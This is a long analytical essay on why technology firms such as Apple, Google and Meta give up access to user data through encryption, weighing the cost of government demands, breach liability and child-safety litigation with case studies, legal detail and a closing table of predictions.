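A firm that can read its users' data has to deal with demands from everyone who has a legal right to ask for it. It may give up access partly to avoid this work, and the work avoided is the saving S in the inequality. The best-known account of how firms resist such demands is a 2018 article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. It is about "surveillance intermediaries", his term for companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook that stand between the police and the data they want. Rozenshtein was working at the Department of Justice when he posted the article, according to Lawfare, so he also knew the government's side.

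Rozenshtein argues that these companies have financial and ideological incentives to resist. They can do only what the law strictly requires and go to court over the rest, lobby for tighter limits on surveillance, or redesign their products to make surveillance harder, which he calls "technological unilateralism". Only redesign can bind the firm itself, because a firm that litigates or lobbies can still comply if it loses.

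### Why redesign may work better than going to court

Firms often lose in court, and even a victory may not last. In 2013 Microsoft refused to comply with an American warrant for emails it stored in Ireland, and an appeals court eventually agreed with it. *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, points out that Microsoft was unusually well placed to bring this case because it tried to keep each customer's data in a nearby data centre, and so could easily tell which country an email was in. Facebook and Google constantly moved data around the world and would have found a rule based on where data was stored hard to follow. But in March 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which obliges American providers to produce data wherever they store it, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case the next month.

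Samuel (2018), in *The New Writs of Assistance*, is pessimistic about legal resistance in general, because Congress has given the government wide powers to demand data and judges have long ordered third parties to help the police. In one of his examples, police in Bentonville, Arkansas, got a warrant for recordings from an Amazon Echo speaker in a house where a man had died. Amazon fought the warrant until the suspect agreed to let it hand over the data. Samuel concludes that we should expect the government to be able to learn whatever a provider knows, and that it would be better to limit what providers collect and how long they keep it. He wants regulators to set those limits, but a firm can also set one itself by encrypting its users' messages.

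Some firms have not wanted to resist government demands. After the attacks of September 2001, AT&T gave the National Security Agency access to an enormous amount of internet traffic, and leaked documents describe the company as "highly collaborative". *Cooperation or Resistance?* uses such cases to argue that incentives differ between firms and change over time. It also describes how Google resisted a subpoena for data on millions of searches in January 2006, calling it overly broad and onerous, while Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL complied with similar subpoenas without objecting. Google was days away from launching a censored search engine in China, and many commentators suspected that it wanted to protect its reputation. A firm's complaints about burden are therefore weak evidence that it resisted because of the burden.

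### What it takes to answer a demand

At a large firm, a demand usually arrives through an online portal. Staff first check that it is genuine. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers posing as police officers the year before. Staff then check whether the document entitles the sender to the data. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, a subpoena is enough for a subscriber's name and payment details, but the police normally need a warrant for the content of messages. Meta's *Government Requests for User Data* states that the company may reject a demand that appears too broad or vague, or ask for more detail. *Government Information Requests*, from Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, states that a full response takes much longer than a first reply because of the legal checks and the correspondence with the government concerned.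 Finally, staff find the data, separate it from everything else and send it.

Much of the difficulty of answering a demand is working out what the police want. For *Internet Technology Companies as Evidence Intermediaries*, Fang (2024) conducted 47 interviews with company staff who review search warrants and with the investigators and prosecutors who write them. Investigators know the case but often not how the company stores its data, so they describe what they want in informal or outdated terms. Staff often know little about the case, so they ask about the investigation, reword the demand and adopt standard readings of recurring phrases. They also keep some knowledge of the company's systems to themselves, and they tend to narrow a broad warrant by dates, number of accounts or volume of data. As a result, the police sometimes receive evidence that the warrant did not cover, or fail to receive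 evidence that it did.

Fang found that staff mainly want to process warrants quickly, and that helping or resisting the government comes second. This fits the idea that firms see demands as a chore they would like to reduce, and fits less well with the idea that they routinely defy the police. But the people who process warrants do not design the products, so the interviews cannot show whether executives chose encryption to reduce this work.

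The number of government demands has grown. According to *Cooperation or Resistance?*, American law enforcement sent 32,716 requests to Facebook and 16,823 to Google in the first half of 2017. In all of 2022, Meta received 125,877 American demands and Google 107,306, according to figures Fang collected from the companies' reports. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* reports 374,516 requests worldwide in the first half of 2025, up from 322,062 in the previous six months, for a total of almost 700,000 in a year. The United States sent 81,064 of the requests in the first half of 2025, and 77.3% of these came with an order forbidding Meta to tell the user. Apple's six-monthly reports cover requests from governments and from private parties in the United States. Australia sent Apple 762 requests in the first half of 2025, according to Information Age's *Apple hands Australian notification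 data to law enforcement*.

Meta's total rose by 16% while end-to-end encryption was already the default for personal chats on Messenger. Governments might have sent even more requests without it, and Meta can still read much of what people post on Facebook and Instagram, but encryption did not stop governments from asking. When a warrant for encrypted messages arrives, staff still have to check it and hand over whatever account details the firm holds. Unless the requests stop, encryption spares staff only the work of finding and producing the messages.

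### A wiretap law that spares firms without the key

American law contains one explicit reward for not having a key. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires phone companies to build their networks so that the police can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. But under the Act's exception for encryption, section 1002(b)(3) of title 47 of the United States Code, a carrier must decrypt a customer's communication only if it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. A carrier that sells encrypted calls can therefore avoid this duty by not keeping the keys. The House committee's report on the bill confirmed that carriers were free to offer encryption they could not undo.

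This incentive applies to few of the firms that adopted end-to-end encryption. The act covers telecommunications carriers, and in 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended it to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. It excludes "information services", a category that includes electronic messaging, so WhatsApp and iMessage had no duty under the act to build in wiretapping and did not need the exception. The act also does not deal with data stored on a locked phone. The phone companies that could have used the exception mostly went on carrying calls and texts that they could read, so the exception alone was evidently not enough to make a firm give up its keys.

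An older law still lets a judge order messaging firms to give the technical help that a wiretap requires, but it is unclear how far that duty extends to encrypted services. Reuters reported in 2018 that the Department of Justice had tried to make Facebook intercept voice calls on Messenger in a case about the MS-13 gang in Fresno, California. Facebook argued that it would have to rewrite the app for all its users or hack the suspect's phone. The judge refused to hold the company in contempt, but the proceedings were secret, so other firms could learn little from his reasons.

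### The Brooklyn iPhone

Before iOS 8, Apple routinely unlocked phones for the police. CNET reported in May 2013 that the company had a waiting list for these requests and had told one federal agent to expect a delay of at least seven weeks. In Brooklyn, a request to unlock a phone that still ran the older system led to litigation.

In October 2015 federal prosecutors asked a magistrate judge, James Orenstein, to order Apple to get past the passcode on an iPhone 5s belonging to Jun Feng, the defendant in a drug case. The phone ran iOS 7, so Apple could still extract some of its data. By the government's count, Apple had helped in at least 70 similar cases. Before ruling, Orenstein asked Apple whether complying would be burdensome.

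Apple replied that it could not extract data from phones running iOS 8 or later, which by then were about nine in ten of its devices. For Feng's phone, it had to argue instead that the order would be a burden. It conceded that extracting data from one working phone would probably not cost much by itself, but said that the requests added up, that its engineers might have to testify at trials, and that customers would trust it less if it opened their phones. On 29 February 2016, Orenstein refused the order. He reasoned that Congress had already passed detailed laws on what companies must do for investigators, and prosecutors could not use the All Writs Act to impose a duty that Congress had left out. The government appealed, but dropped the case in April after somebody gave it the passcode.

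Apple therefore spent six months in litigation that iOS 8 might have spared it, although the San Bernardino case showed that Apple could end up in court over a newer phone too. Apple's brief suggests that the company cared less about staff time than about its reputation, and damage to reputation belongs under D because it drives customers away. The brief is limited evidence of motive, because Apple filed it a year after releasing iOS 8 and its lawyers had to stress whatever burdens a judge might accept.

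### Google's location records

Google went further in 2023, when it began to give up the location records that police sought through geofence warrants. Its Location History service logged a phone's position about every two minutes for users who had switched it on, and stored the results on Google's servers. A geofence warrant requires a company to identify the phones that were near a crime scene at the relevant time. Google received its first in 2016. IAPP's *Google publishes history of US geofence warrants* (2021) reports that it received 982 in 2018 and 11,554 in 2020. By 2021 geofence warrants made up a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States.

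These warrants took more work than most. Google developed a three-step procedure for them, which the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police drew a circle with a radius of 150 meters around the building, and Google gave them location data, without names, for 19 users who had been inside it within half an hour of the robbery. The police picked nine of these users, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including those outside the circle. The police then chose three, and Google identified them. One was Okello Chatrie, whom a federal grand jury later charged with the robbery. A federal appeals court observed in 2024 that the first step required Google to search the records of 592 million accounts.

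Many requests were far broader. In a brief to the Supreme Court, Google (2026) described a warrant for seven areas of Albuquerque, New Mexico, that would have covered more than 3,000 users, including over a thousand at a funeral service. It would not have covered the main suspect, because he had never turned on Location History. From 2022, Google objected to more than 3,000 geofence warrants on constitutional grounds. It usually sent a letter refusing to comply with the warrant as written, and in over 2,500 cases the police never replied. In most of the other cases, the police agreed to narrow or withdraw the warrant. When they refused, Google went to court.

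In December 2023 Google announced that it would move Location History onto users' own devices, with optional backups that it could not read. Google's *Updates to Location History and new controls coming soon to Maps* gives privacy and "even more control over your data" as the reasons and does not mention warrants. But an anonymous employee told Forbes that the change was "explicitly" meant to end geofence warrants, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Maps receives privacy upgrades reportedly designed to end geofence warrants* (2023). Only one source made this claim, but the design fits it, since the move had little noticeable effect for users beyond putting the data out of Google's reach.

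Google may have wanted to avoid bad publicity as well as the work of answering demands. Bloomberg reported, in a story reprinted by TechCentral, that the change came three months after Bloomberg Businessweek had investigated how the police used Google's data, sometimes against people who had nothing to do with the crime. Abortion had also made location records politically sensitive. In July 2022, a week after the Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion, Google promised to delete records of visits to abortion clinics.

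Google finished the move in July 2025 and says it can no longer respond to geofence warrants for Location History. Apple had never kept comparable records, and reported only 13 geofence warrants in the first half of 2022, according to Tech Newsday's *Google dumps location data to reduce “geofence warrant”s* (2023). The contrast suggests that being unable to answer demands can keep them away. A firm's willingness to cooperate also matters. The police had sent geofence warrants to Uber, Lyft and Snapchat too, but Google was "the only one known to respond", according to a lower court quoted by the Supreme Court. Google had probably encouraged the police to send these warrants by building a reliable procedure for answering them.

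On 29 June 2026 the court ruled by six votes to three that the police had conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's location data, so the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, applied. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Tech Policy Press' *Who's Regulating Police Technology?* reports that since 2020 Google had objected to any geofence demand that came without a warrant. The police responded by getting warrants, so an earlier ruling like this one would not have spared Google much work.

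The police also have other ways of finding out who was near a crime. In a "tower dump", a phone company hands over records of every phone that connected to a particular mast. Arnold & Porter's *Signal Lost* (2026) reports that investigators have used tower dumps routinely for more than a decade, but that on 5 August 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi held that no warrant for one can be constitutional. Other courts may disagree. Phone companies cannot easily copy Google's solution, because a network has to know which mast is serving a phone. They could, however, delete the records sooner. Google still gets demands for other data. The digital rights group EFF (2023) pointed out that Google collects location information outside Location History, and that the police can still obtain warrants for named users. The police can also ask Google who searched for a particular address, a demand that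 the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* discusses alongside geofence warrants.

### Demands from several governments

A firm with customers in many countries has to answer to all their governments. In 2017 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, argued that technology companies should become a "Digital Switzerland". Eichensehr (2019), in *Digital Switzerlands*, takes the phrase to claim that the companies are on a par with governments and in some sense neutral between them. Neither claim is wholly convincing, because the companies have no territory and, in her words, are "subject to compulsion wherever they operate". American companies also remain closely associated with the United States.

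Neutrality is especially difficult for a company that can read its users' data. If it gives messages to American prosecutors, it has to explain to Brazil or India why it won't do the same for theirs. If it treats all governments alike, it will end up helping some that persecute their critics. Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities account information that helped convict the journalist Shi Tao, who received a ten-year sentence in 2005. Members of Congress later berated Yahoo's executives for it. A company without the keys to its users' data can give every government the same answer and does not have to decide which ones to help. Avoiding that decision is a better reason for self-binding than saving staff time, because more staff would not have solved Yahoo's problem.

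Governments do not always accept the answer, however. In March 2016 Brazilian police arrested Diego Dzodan, a Facebook vice-president, because WhatsApp had not produced messages in a drug case, and he spent a night in jail. Brazilian judges ordered phone companies to block WhatsApp nationwide in December 2015 and again in May and July 2016, but higher courts lifted each block within about a day. India issued rules in 2021 that would make large messaging services identify the first sender of a message on demand. WhatsApp sued, and in 2024 its lawyer told the Delhi High Court that it would leave the country if it had to break its encryption. Apple's dispute with Britain over encrypted iCloud data is another example.

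A firm that binds itself may therefore face a few serious confrontations instead of thousands of small demands. Apple, Google and Meta can afford to fight them, but they could lose far more than the wages of a compliance department. A confrontation in India, for example, could put WhatsApp's largest market at risk, with hundreds of millions of users.

### What the saving is worth

The direct saving from answering fewer demands is small for the largest firms, and governments already pay part of the cost. The Stored Communications Act entitles providers to be reimbursed for the reasonable cost of finding and supplying many kinds of data, though generally not basic phone records. In January 2020 the New York Times reported that Google had begun charging American authorities $45 for a subpoena, $60 for a wiretap and $245 for a search warrant. If each of the roughly 700,000 government requests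 Meta received in the year to June 2025 cost $245 to handle, the total would be about $170 million, or 0.1% of the company's 2024 revenue. Even four times that amount would be a minor expense, and encryption would remove only part of it.

Demands for metadata, meaning information about messages other than their content, would remain. An FBI document that became public in 2021 states that WhatsApp can report every 15 minutes whom a suspect is exchanging messages with. Apple still receives requests for the tokens it uses to send notifications to a particular device, which can help identify the owner. Information Age reports that in early 2025 police in Australia asked for four such tokens in two requests, and that Apple granted one request and refused the other. A provider that stops holding content may even receive more requests for metadata, because the police can still get it.

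Geofence warrants are the strongest case for this view, since Google could stop answering them altogether, but the sums are smaller still. At $245 each, the 11,554 warrants of 2020 would have cost Google less than $3 million. If each of its 3,000 later objections took $5,000 worth of lawyers' time, which is a guess, that would add $15 million over several years, for a company whose annual revenue exceeded $300 billion. Saved effort alone can hardly explain why Google rebuilt a service that over 500 million people had switched on. Google more plausibly wanted to stop being the one company that the police, the courts and the press associated with these searches. It also kept other location data, so it gave up less by making the change, and even a modest saving can be enough to persuade a firm that gives up little.

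Having fewer demands to answer can matter much more to a small organization. In 2016 a federal grand jury in Virginia subpoenaed Open Whisper Systems, the group that then ran Signal, for information about two phone numbers. Only one had a Signal account, and the group could supply only the dates when the user had joined and when the account had last connected. It still needed lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union to challenge the order that forbade it to discuss the subpoena.

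## The view that firms wanted less liability for the data they hold

When thieves steal customers' data, the firm that stored it may have to notify the victims, pay fines and defend lawsuits. Encryption reduces this risk, which is L in the inequality, because scrambled data is of little use to a thief. On this view, firms gave up access to messages and files much as a shop keeps little cash overnight. Apple made this argument publicly when it introduced Advanced Data Protection for iCloud, telling customers that the number of data breaches had more than tripled between 2013 and 2021. Critics of end-to-end encryption suspect that firms want to avoid blame for what they would see if they looked.

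### How breach laws treat encrypted data

A California law that took effect in July 2003 was the first in the United States to make firms tell people when somebody had taken their data, and every state has had such a law since 2018. The notices are expensive, and they alert reporters and lawyers as well as customers. Most of these laws exempt encrypted data, though the terms vary. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, list the laws of 40 states and the District of Columbia at the end of 2008. By their reading, 26 states exempted all encrypted data, and another ten did so unless the thief also had the key. California was among the 26, but since 2017 it has required a notice when the thief probably has the key.

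California also lets people sue a firm without proving they lost money if the firm's poor security allowed the theft of certain personal data. When this right took effect in 2020, damages ran from $100 to $750 per person, so a theft affecting a million Californians could cost a firm $100 million to $750 million. Except for login details, the stolen data must have been unencrypted for people to sue under this right.

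The federal rules for health records work similarly. Since 2009, regulations under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) have required hospitals and insurers to notify patients when someone improperly obtains "unsecured" records. The Department of Health and Human Services treats records as secured if encryption makes them unreadable and the thief did not get the key. It advises hospitals to store the key separately from the data.

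In the European Union, Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires security that suits the risk, and lists encryption as one example. Article 34 requires a firm to tell people about a breach that is likely to put them at high risk. Article 34(3)(a) lifts that duty if the firm had already made the data unintelligible to anyone without authorization, for instance by encrypting it. The firm may still have to report the breach to a regulator. Fines for violating these articles can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

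Under all these rules, a firm can hold the key itself. If it keeps its keys on a separate, well-guarded computer and a thief copies only the encrypted database, the firm qualifies for most of the exemptions, just as a firm without keys would. Breach law therefore gives firms a good reason to encrypt data but only a small extra reason to adopt a self-binding design.

The gain from giving up the keys depends on how often thieves would otherwise get them. The imaginary firm's expected loss from breaches was $4 million a year. Counting that whole sum as a gain from binding assumes that the firm would otherwise leave its data unencrypted. If it could instead encrypt the data and keep the keys, and thieves got the keys in a quarter of breaches, ordinary encryption would save $3 million a year and giving up the keys would save only the remaining $1 million. In general, if *p* is the chance of a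 breach, *C* its cost and *q* the share of breaches in which the thief can also decrypt the data, ordinary encryption saves *p*(1 − *q*)*C* and giving up the keys saves a further *pqC*.

If L is $1 million, binding gains the firm $12 million and costs it $14 million, so the firm would do better to keep its keys. It would break even only if thieves got the keys in three-quarters of breaches. Liability for stolen data can therefore explain a self-binding design mainly in firms that worry about their own staff or the theft of their keys.

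### What a firm gains by giving up the keys

Under the principle of least privilege, a rule in security engineering, nobody should have more access than their job requires. The Carnegie Endowment's *Likely Future Adoption of User-Controlled Encryption* (2019) applied this rule to service providers, noting that many law-abiding customers want to hold their own encryption keys in case the provider misuses their data or loses it to thieves. The paper predicted that developers would eventually let users hold the keys wherever customers wanted this and the product could work without provider access. It expected most email to remain readable by providers, because people forget their passwords and want the provider to filter spam and search large mailboxes.

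Ordinary encryption does little against an employee whose job includes reading the data. The mortgage lender Countrywide emphasized encryption and access controls in its privacy policies. Between 2006 and 2008, as Miller and Tucker recount, one of its employees downloaded records on up to two million customers and prospects and sold them to mortgage brokers as sales leads. Countrywide could not have locked itself out of its data, because a lender has to read loan applications, but a messaging company does not need to read its users' messages. In 2010 Google dismissed an engineer who, according to Gawker, had read teenagers' chats. End-to-end encryption would have prevented him from reading them.

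Outsiders can also steal a provider's keys. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read email at 22 organizations, including the US State Department. If users alone had held the keys to that email, the hackers would have found only scrambled text on Microsoft's servers. To read it, they would have had to break into users' devices one at a time, which is slower and limits the size of any single breach.

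Many of the most quoted estimates of breach costs come from companies that sell security products, so firms' own disclosures are a better guide. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase told investors that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy customers' records. It estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million, including refunds to customers whom the criminals then tricked. UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, reported that an attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare cost it about $3.1 billion in 2024, though much of that came from disruption that encryption would not have prevented. Most incidents cost far less, and Sasha Romanosky, an economist at the research institute RAND, estimated in 2016 that a typical one cost a firm less than $200,000.

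A company that stores hundreds of millions of people's private messages has more reason to fear a rare disaster than a typical incident. The damage from a theft of all WhatsApp conversations would be hard to estimate, and the company might not survive it. That risk is a better reason to adopt a self-binding design than any exemption from sending notices.

### Encryption in American hospitals

Exemptions change what firms buy. Miller and Tucker studied 4,325 American hospitals from 2005 to 2008, using an annual survey of their computer systems and a volunteer-compiled list of publicized data losses. In states that exempted all encrypted data, the share of hospitals using encryption software rose from 38% before the law to 52% after it. In states with breach laws but no blanket exemption, it rose only from 50% to 54%. In states that exempted encrypted data but left hospitals out of the law,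 encryption spread no faster among hospitals than in states without the exemption. This makes it more likely that hospitals bought the software because of the exemption.

The study is better known for its other result, that hospitals with encryption software publicized more data losses. The average hospital had a 1.9% chance of a publicized loss in any year, and Miller and Tucker found that encryption raised that chance by about 0.4 percentage points after allowing for a hospital's size, finances and other software. But hospitals with more to lose might have been more likely to buy encryption, which could produce the same pattern. So they used the state exemptions, which should have affected whether a hospital encrypted but not, by themselves, its chance of losing data. The estimate then rose to 1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 1.9.

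The increase came mainly from fraud by insiders and lost equipment. Miller and Tucker suggest that hospitals became complacent about who could open their files, and that staff took less care of laptops they believed to be secure. In 2006 a thief took a laptop from the car of a nurse at Troy Beaumont Hospital, near Detroit. It held the encrypted records of 28,400 patients, but the nurse had kept the username and password with it. Miller and Tucker also suspect that hospitals that encrypted to qualify for an exemption did so less thoroughly than those that wanted to protect their patients.

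The researchers acknowledge that these explanations are guesses, because the study had no data on how staff behaved. The survey asked only whether a hospital used encryption, not which files it covered. The volunteers could list only losses that became public, and there were few cases of each type. The study also counted losses, not the harm they caused, so a missing laptop that nobody could read counted as much as one that exposed every patient's data. It therefore does not show that encryption makes patients less safe. However, encryption did not keep hospitals out of court. In all nine cases where the news coverage mentioned a consumer lawsuit, the hospital had already adopted encryption.

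The study is also about software whose keys hospital staff could use, so it offers little evidence about products like WhatsApp, where nobody at the company can open a message. If anything, the finding about insider fraud is a reason for a firm to give up its keys when it can do its work without them.

### The charge that firms encrypt so as not to know

Under federal law, an American provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Since 2024, a large provider that knowingly fails to report has faced fines of up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that. But the law does not require providers to search for the material. A firm that cannot see its users' messages rarely learns of material it would have to report, and it doesn't need moderators to review the messages. NCMEC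 said that Meta's introduction of end-to-end encryption on Messenger, without an exception for abuse material, had "placed millions of children in grave danger", according to Vumetric's *Nevada sues to deny kids access to Meta's Messenger encryption* (2024).

A firm that only wanted to avoid knowing what it holds could stop looking, which is cheaper than redesigning its product. In 2023, Apple could still decrypt most of its customers' iCloud photos, but it did not scan them as Google and Meta scanned theirs. Apple made 267 reports to NCMEC that year, while Google made about 1.5 million and Meta more than 30 million. Encryption gives a firm a better excuse, because people will blame a company that chooses not to look but may be more forgiving of one that can't.

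Messenger's change did reduce the number of reports. In 2022 Meta sent NCMEC more than 27 million reports of abuse material, 85% of all those it received, according to Eighth Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* (2026), a ruling by a Nevada state judge. NCMEC's total from all firms fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, the first full year after Meta began encrypting Messenger chats by default. Part of the fall came from a new way of combining reports about the same event. Counted by incident, the 2024 figure was 29.2 million, still 7 million below the 2023 total. Messenger probably accounts for much of the difference, though the totals cannot show how much. An investigator in Nevada testified in March 2024, when the rollout was still under way, that his state had received fewer reports from Meta since December 2023. The judge noted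 that nobody had offered another explanation.

Meta had expected a larger fall. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued the company in 2023, alleging that it let predators reach children through Facebook and Instagram. He obtained internal documents that became public in February 2026 and were described in a Reuters story carried by BusinessWorld. A briefing from February 2019 estimated that if Messenger had been encrypted, Meta would have sent NCMEC 6.4 million reports in 2018 instead of 18.4 million, a drop of 65%. A later version added that Meta would have been unable to volunteer data to the police in 600 child exploitation cases, 1,454 cases of sextortion (blackmail with intimate pictures), 152 terrorism cases and nine threatened school shootings.

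Senior staff objected to the plan to encrypt Messenger. In March 2019, as Mark Zuckerberg prepared to announce it, Meta's head of content policy, Monika Bickert, wrote, "We are about to do a bad thing as a company." Antigone Davis, the head of safety, warned that encrypting Messenger would be far worse than encrypting WhatsApp. She wrote that Facebook helped paedophiles find children and then move the conversation to Messenger, whereas WhatsApp did not make it easy to meet strangers.

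Meta replied that these warnings had led it to build new protections before it switched encryption on in 2023. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that all the protections work in encrypted chats. They include special accounts for minors, which stop adults from starting conversations with children they don't know. Davis testified in Nevada that Meta looks for suspicious accounts using about 60 signals, such as attempts to befriend many unconnected minors, and that users can still report a message and send Meta its contents. She also called the number of reports a poor measure of safety. Many reports concern pictures that people have shared with no sign of sexual interest in children, and the police can do little with them.

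This reply is partly persuasive. Preventing contact is better than detecting abuse afterwards, and Meta says it spent $20 billion on safety and security between 2016 and 2023, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to save money on policing. But another internal document, quoted in the Eighth Judicial District Court's ruling, stated that over 90% of the cases Meta's own scanning caught on Messenger involved images of child exploitation. Because users had reported few such images, the document called the loss of scanning a "major blindspot", and user reports are unlikely to make up for it.

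The documents prove that Meta knew it would see less, but not that it wanted to. In the passages that Reuters and the Nevada judge quote, executives describe seeing less as a drawback, and none of them welcomes it as protection from blame. Ime Archibong, who ran Messenger, testified that Meta was trying to catch up with iMessage and Signal because users had come to expect encryption. Hundreds of engineers, if not thousands, worked on it over five years and rebuilt more than 100 features, while Messenger fell in the app-store rankings because it lacked new ones. His account supports the explanation that Meta was responding to customers, although Davis could not name anyone in Nevada who had asked Meta for encryption.

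The suspicion has some basis, because Meta's lawyers have at times treated knowledge as a legal risk. Law360's *'News To Me'* reports that, in a federal trial in California, states suing Meta revealed that Instagram's in-house counsel had removed data from a presentation on teenagers' safety to reduce the chief executive's "litigation exposure risk". The episode did not involve encryption and does not prove the charge, but it shows that people at Meta sometimes preferred executives not to see damaging facts.

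If Meta hoped that encryption would spare it blame, the plan failed in New Mexico. On 24 March 2026 a jury imposed a $375 million penalty on the company for misleading the public about dangers on its platforms (Nevada Attorney General, *Attorney General Ford Applauds Recent Jury Verdicts Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta was a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the community at large. He added $567 million and ordered new safeguards for children in the state, including a limit of 90 hours a month on Meta's platforms (Huamani and Schuettler, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, 2026). Meta said it would appeal. The case covered far more than encryption, so nobody can say how much of the money was due to encryption.

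### How encryption can create liability

A firm can face legal action for claiming a limit on its access to data that it has not accepted. In November 2020 the Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with Zoom. The commission alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption since at least 2016 while keeping keys that could have let it see and hear its customers' meetings. Zoom had begun offering real end-to-end encryption as an option the month before the settlement was announced. It agreed to set up a security programme, to have outsiders assess it every two years and to stop misrepresenting its protections. It paid no fine, and two of the five commissioners dissented, partly because its customers got nothing. In 2021 Zoom agreed to pay $85 million to settle a class action that covered this claim and several others.

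Texas made a similar accusation against WhatsApp on 21 May 2026, alleging that WhatsApp and Meta can read messages at least sometimes, despite telling customers that they can't, according to Shumaker's *Texas v. Meta and WhatsApp*. If Texas proves this, WhatsApp will have the disadvantages of encryption without its legal benefits. Schelling's point about the "right" to be sued implies that such lawsuits also make honest firms' claims about encryption more believable.

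Even a firm that has given up its keys can be liable for how it describes its encryption. In February 2024 Nevada asked a court to stop Meta from using end-to-end encryption on Messenger for users under 18 in the state. In July 2026 Judge Joanna Kishner found it reasonably likely that Meta had broken the state's law against deceptive trade practices. Meta's public paper on encryption had left out the risks to children that its staff had described to Zuckerberg in 2019. She barred Meta from making false or incomplete statements to young Nevadans about the safety of encryption, but refused to ban the encryption itself, reasoning that the law forbids deception and a ban would not cure it.

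This is a problem for a firm that adopts encryption to win customers, because any advertisement that mentions the benefits but not the dangers may become evidence against it. The firm can solve the problem by disclosing the dangers. That weakens the advertising, but the firm loses much less than it would by giving up the design.

Lawsuits that treat encryption as a product defect are a more serious threat, because no disclosure would answer them. New Mexico used Meta's decision to encrypt Messenger as evidence of harmful design, arguing that it hid crimes from the police. Schneier (2026), in *New Mexico’s Meta Ruling and Encryption*, relays a warning from Techdirt editor Mike Masnick that this approach endangers encryption and security in general. Masnick has since objected, in Techdirt's *New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta’s New Product Manager* (2026), that judges don't understand the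 trade-offs in designing such products. In April 2026 the Nevada Supreme Court let that state's claims against Meta go forward, including product liability and negligence as well as deception (Nevada Supreme Court, *Order Denying Petitions*). Nevada still has to prove its claims, and the trial is set for early 2028, according to the Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Announces Win in Case Against Meta* (2026).

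Meta's defenders reply that children have used WhatsApp and iMessage for years. A legal brief reproduced in Techdirt's *Will Nevada Kill End-To-End Encryption Next Week?* argues that Meta can hardly have acted unconscionably by matching the security of popular products that Nevada had not challenged. The state's own investigator conceded that predators could move to other encrypted services, and that services outside Meta accounted for about 90% of the crimes reported to his unit in southern Nevada in 2023. Nevada answers that Messenger is more dangerous because Facebook and Instagram lead strangers to children, as Davis had argued inside Meta. If courts accept this argument, encryption will carry more legal risk for a social network than for a phone maker or a simple messaging app.

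So far, firms have much less at stake here than they can lose by mishandling data they can read. The two New Mexico awards total $942 million, against a profit of about $60 billion in 2025, and investors seemed unconcerned, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) reported that Meta lost a separate case in the same state in October 2026 and must pay $25 billion for deceiving users about privacy on Facebook. That trial dealt partly with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that harvested the data of 87 million people, most of whom had not consented, according to Law360's *NM Again Hauls Meta To Trial, This Time Over Privacy*. Encrypting Messenger would not have prevented the harvest, because Meta had let an outside app collect the data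 from Facebook profiles, which Meta could read.

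## Which motives explain what firms left unencrypted

The data a firm leaves unencrypted should show why it encrypts the rest. A firm that mainly wants customers will encrypt the data people want kept private, unless doing so would break a feature they care about more. A firm that mainly wants fewer legal demands would probably encrypt the data police request most first. A firm that mainly fears liability would probably start with the data thieves could use to do the most harm or, if Meta's critics are right, the data whose contents it would rather not know.

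A baseline for this test comes from an April 2019 Carnegie Endowment paper, which Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy prepared for a working group of former officials, company representatives, privacy advocates and computer scientists. The paper predicted that, over the next five to ten years and assuming no new law interfered, users would come to hold the keys wherever they wanted to and the provider did not need access.

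The Princeton researchers expected two main obstacles to encryption. The first is data recovery, because a provider that can restore a user's files without her key can also hand them to the police. The second is that some functions run best on the provider's servers. A large mailbox may not fit on a phone, so the server searches it, and a good spam filter compares the mail of many users. They did not think advertising would matter much, because firms were starting to target ads by who people were rather than what they wrote.

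The rule's weak point is the word "need". The researchers conceded in a note that a server can sometimes do such work without seeing the data, and that providers often choose methods that give them more access in order to make money from it.

### How the predictions turned out

The table compares the paper's predictions with what firms offer. The demand ratings are rough judgements, since the paper assumes that some customers will want encryption in almost any product. The entries for Apple come from its *iCloud data security overview*, which lists who holds the keys to each kind of data.

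| Product | Demand | Need for provider access | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Mainly businesses | Spam filtering, search, recovery | Readable | Apple can read it; Google has offered large organizations a keyless version since 2023 |
| Personal messaging | Wide but shallow | Recovery of old messages | Readable in some cases, through stored copies | WhatsApp, iMessage and Messenger encrypt by default; Instagram stopped offering encryption in May 2026 |
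| Workplace chat | Some employers | Search, recovery | Readable | Slack could still read messages in 2025 |
| Calendars | Slight | Recovery, finding meeting times | Readable | Apple can read them |
| Shared documents | Some employers | Recovery, merging edits | Readable | Apple can read them; Proton has offered an encrypted editor since 2024 |
| Audio calls | Wide but shallow | None | Encrypted | FaceTime and WhatsApp encrypt by default; Zoom has offered it as an option since 2020 |
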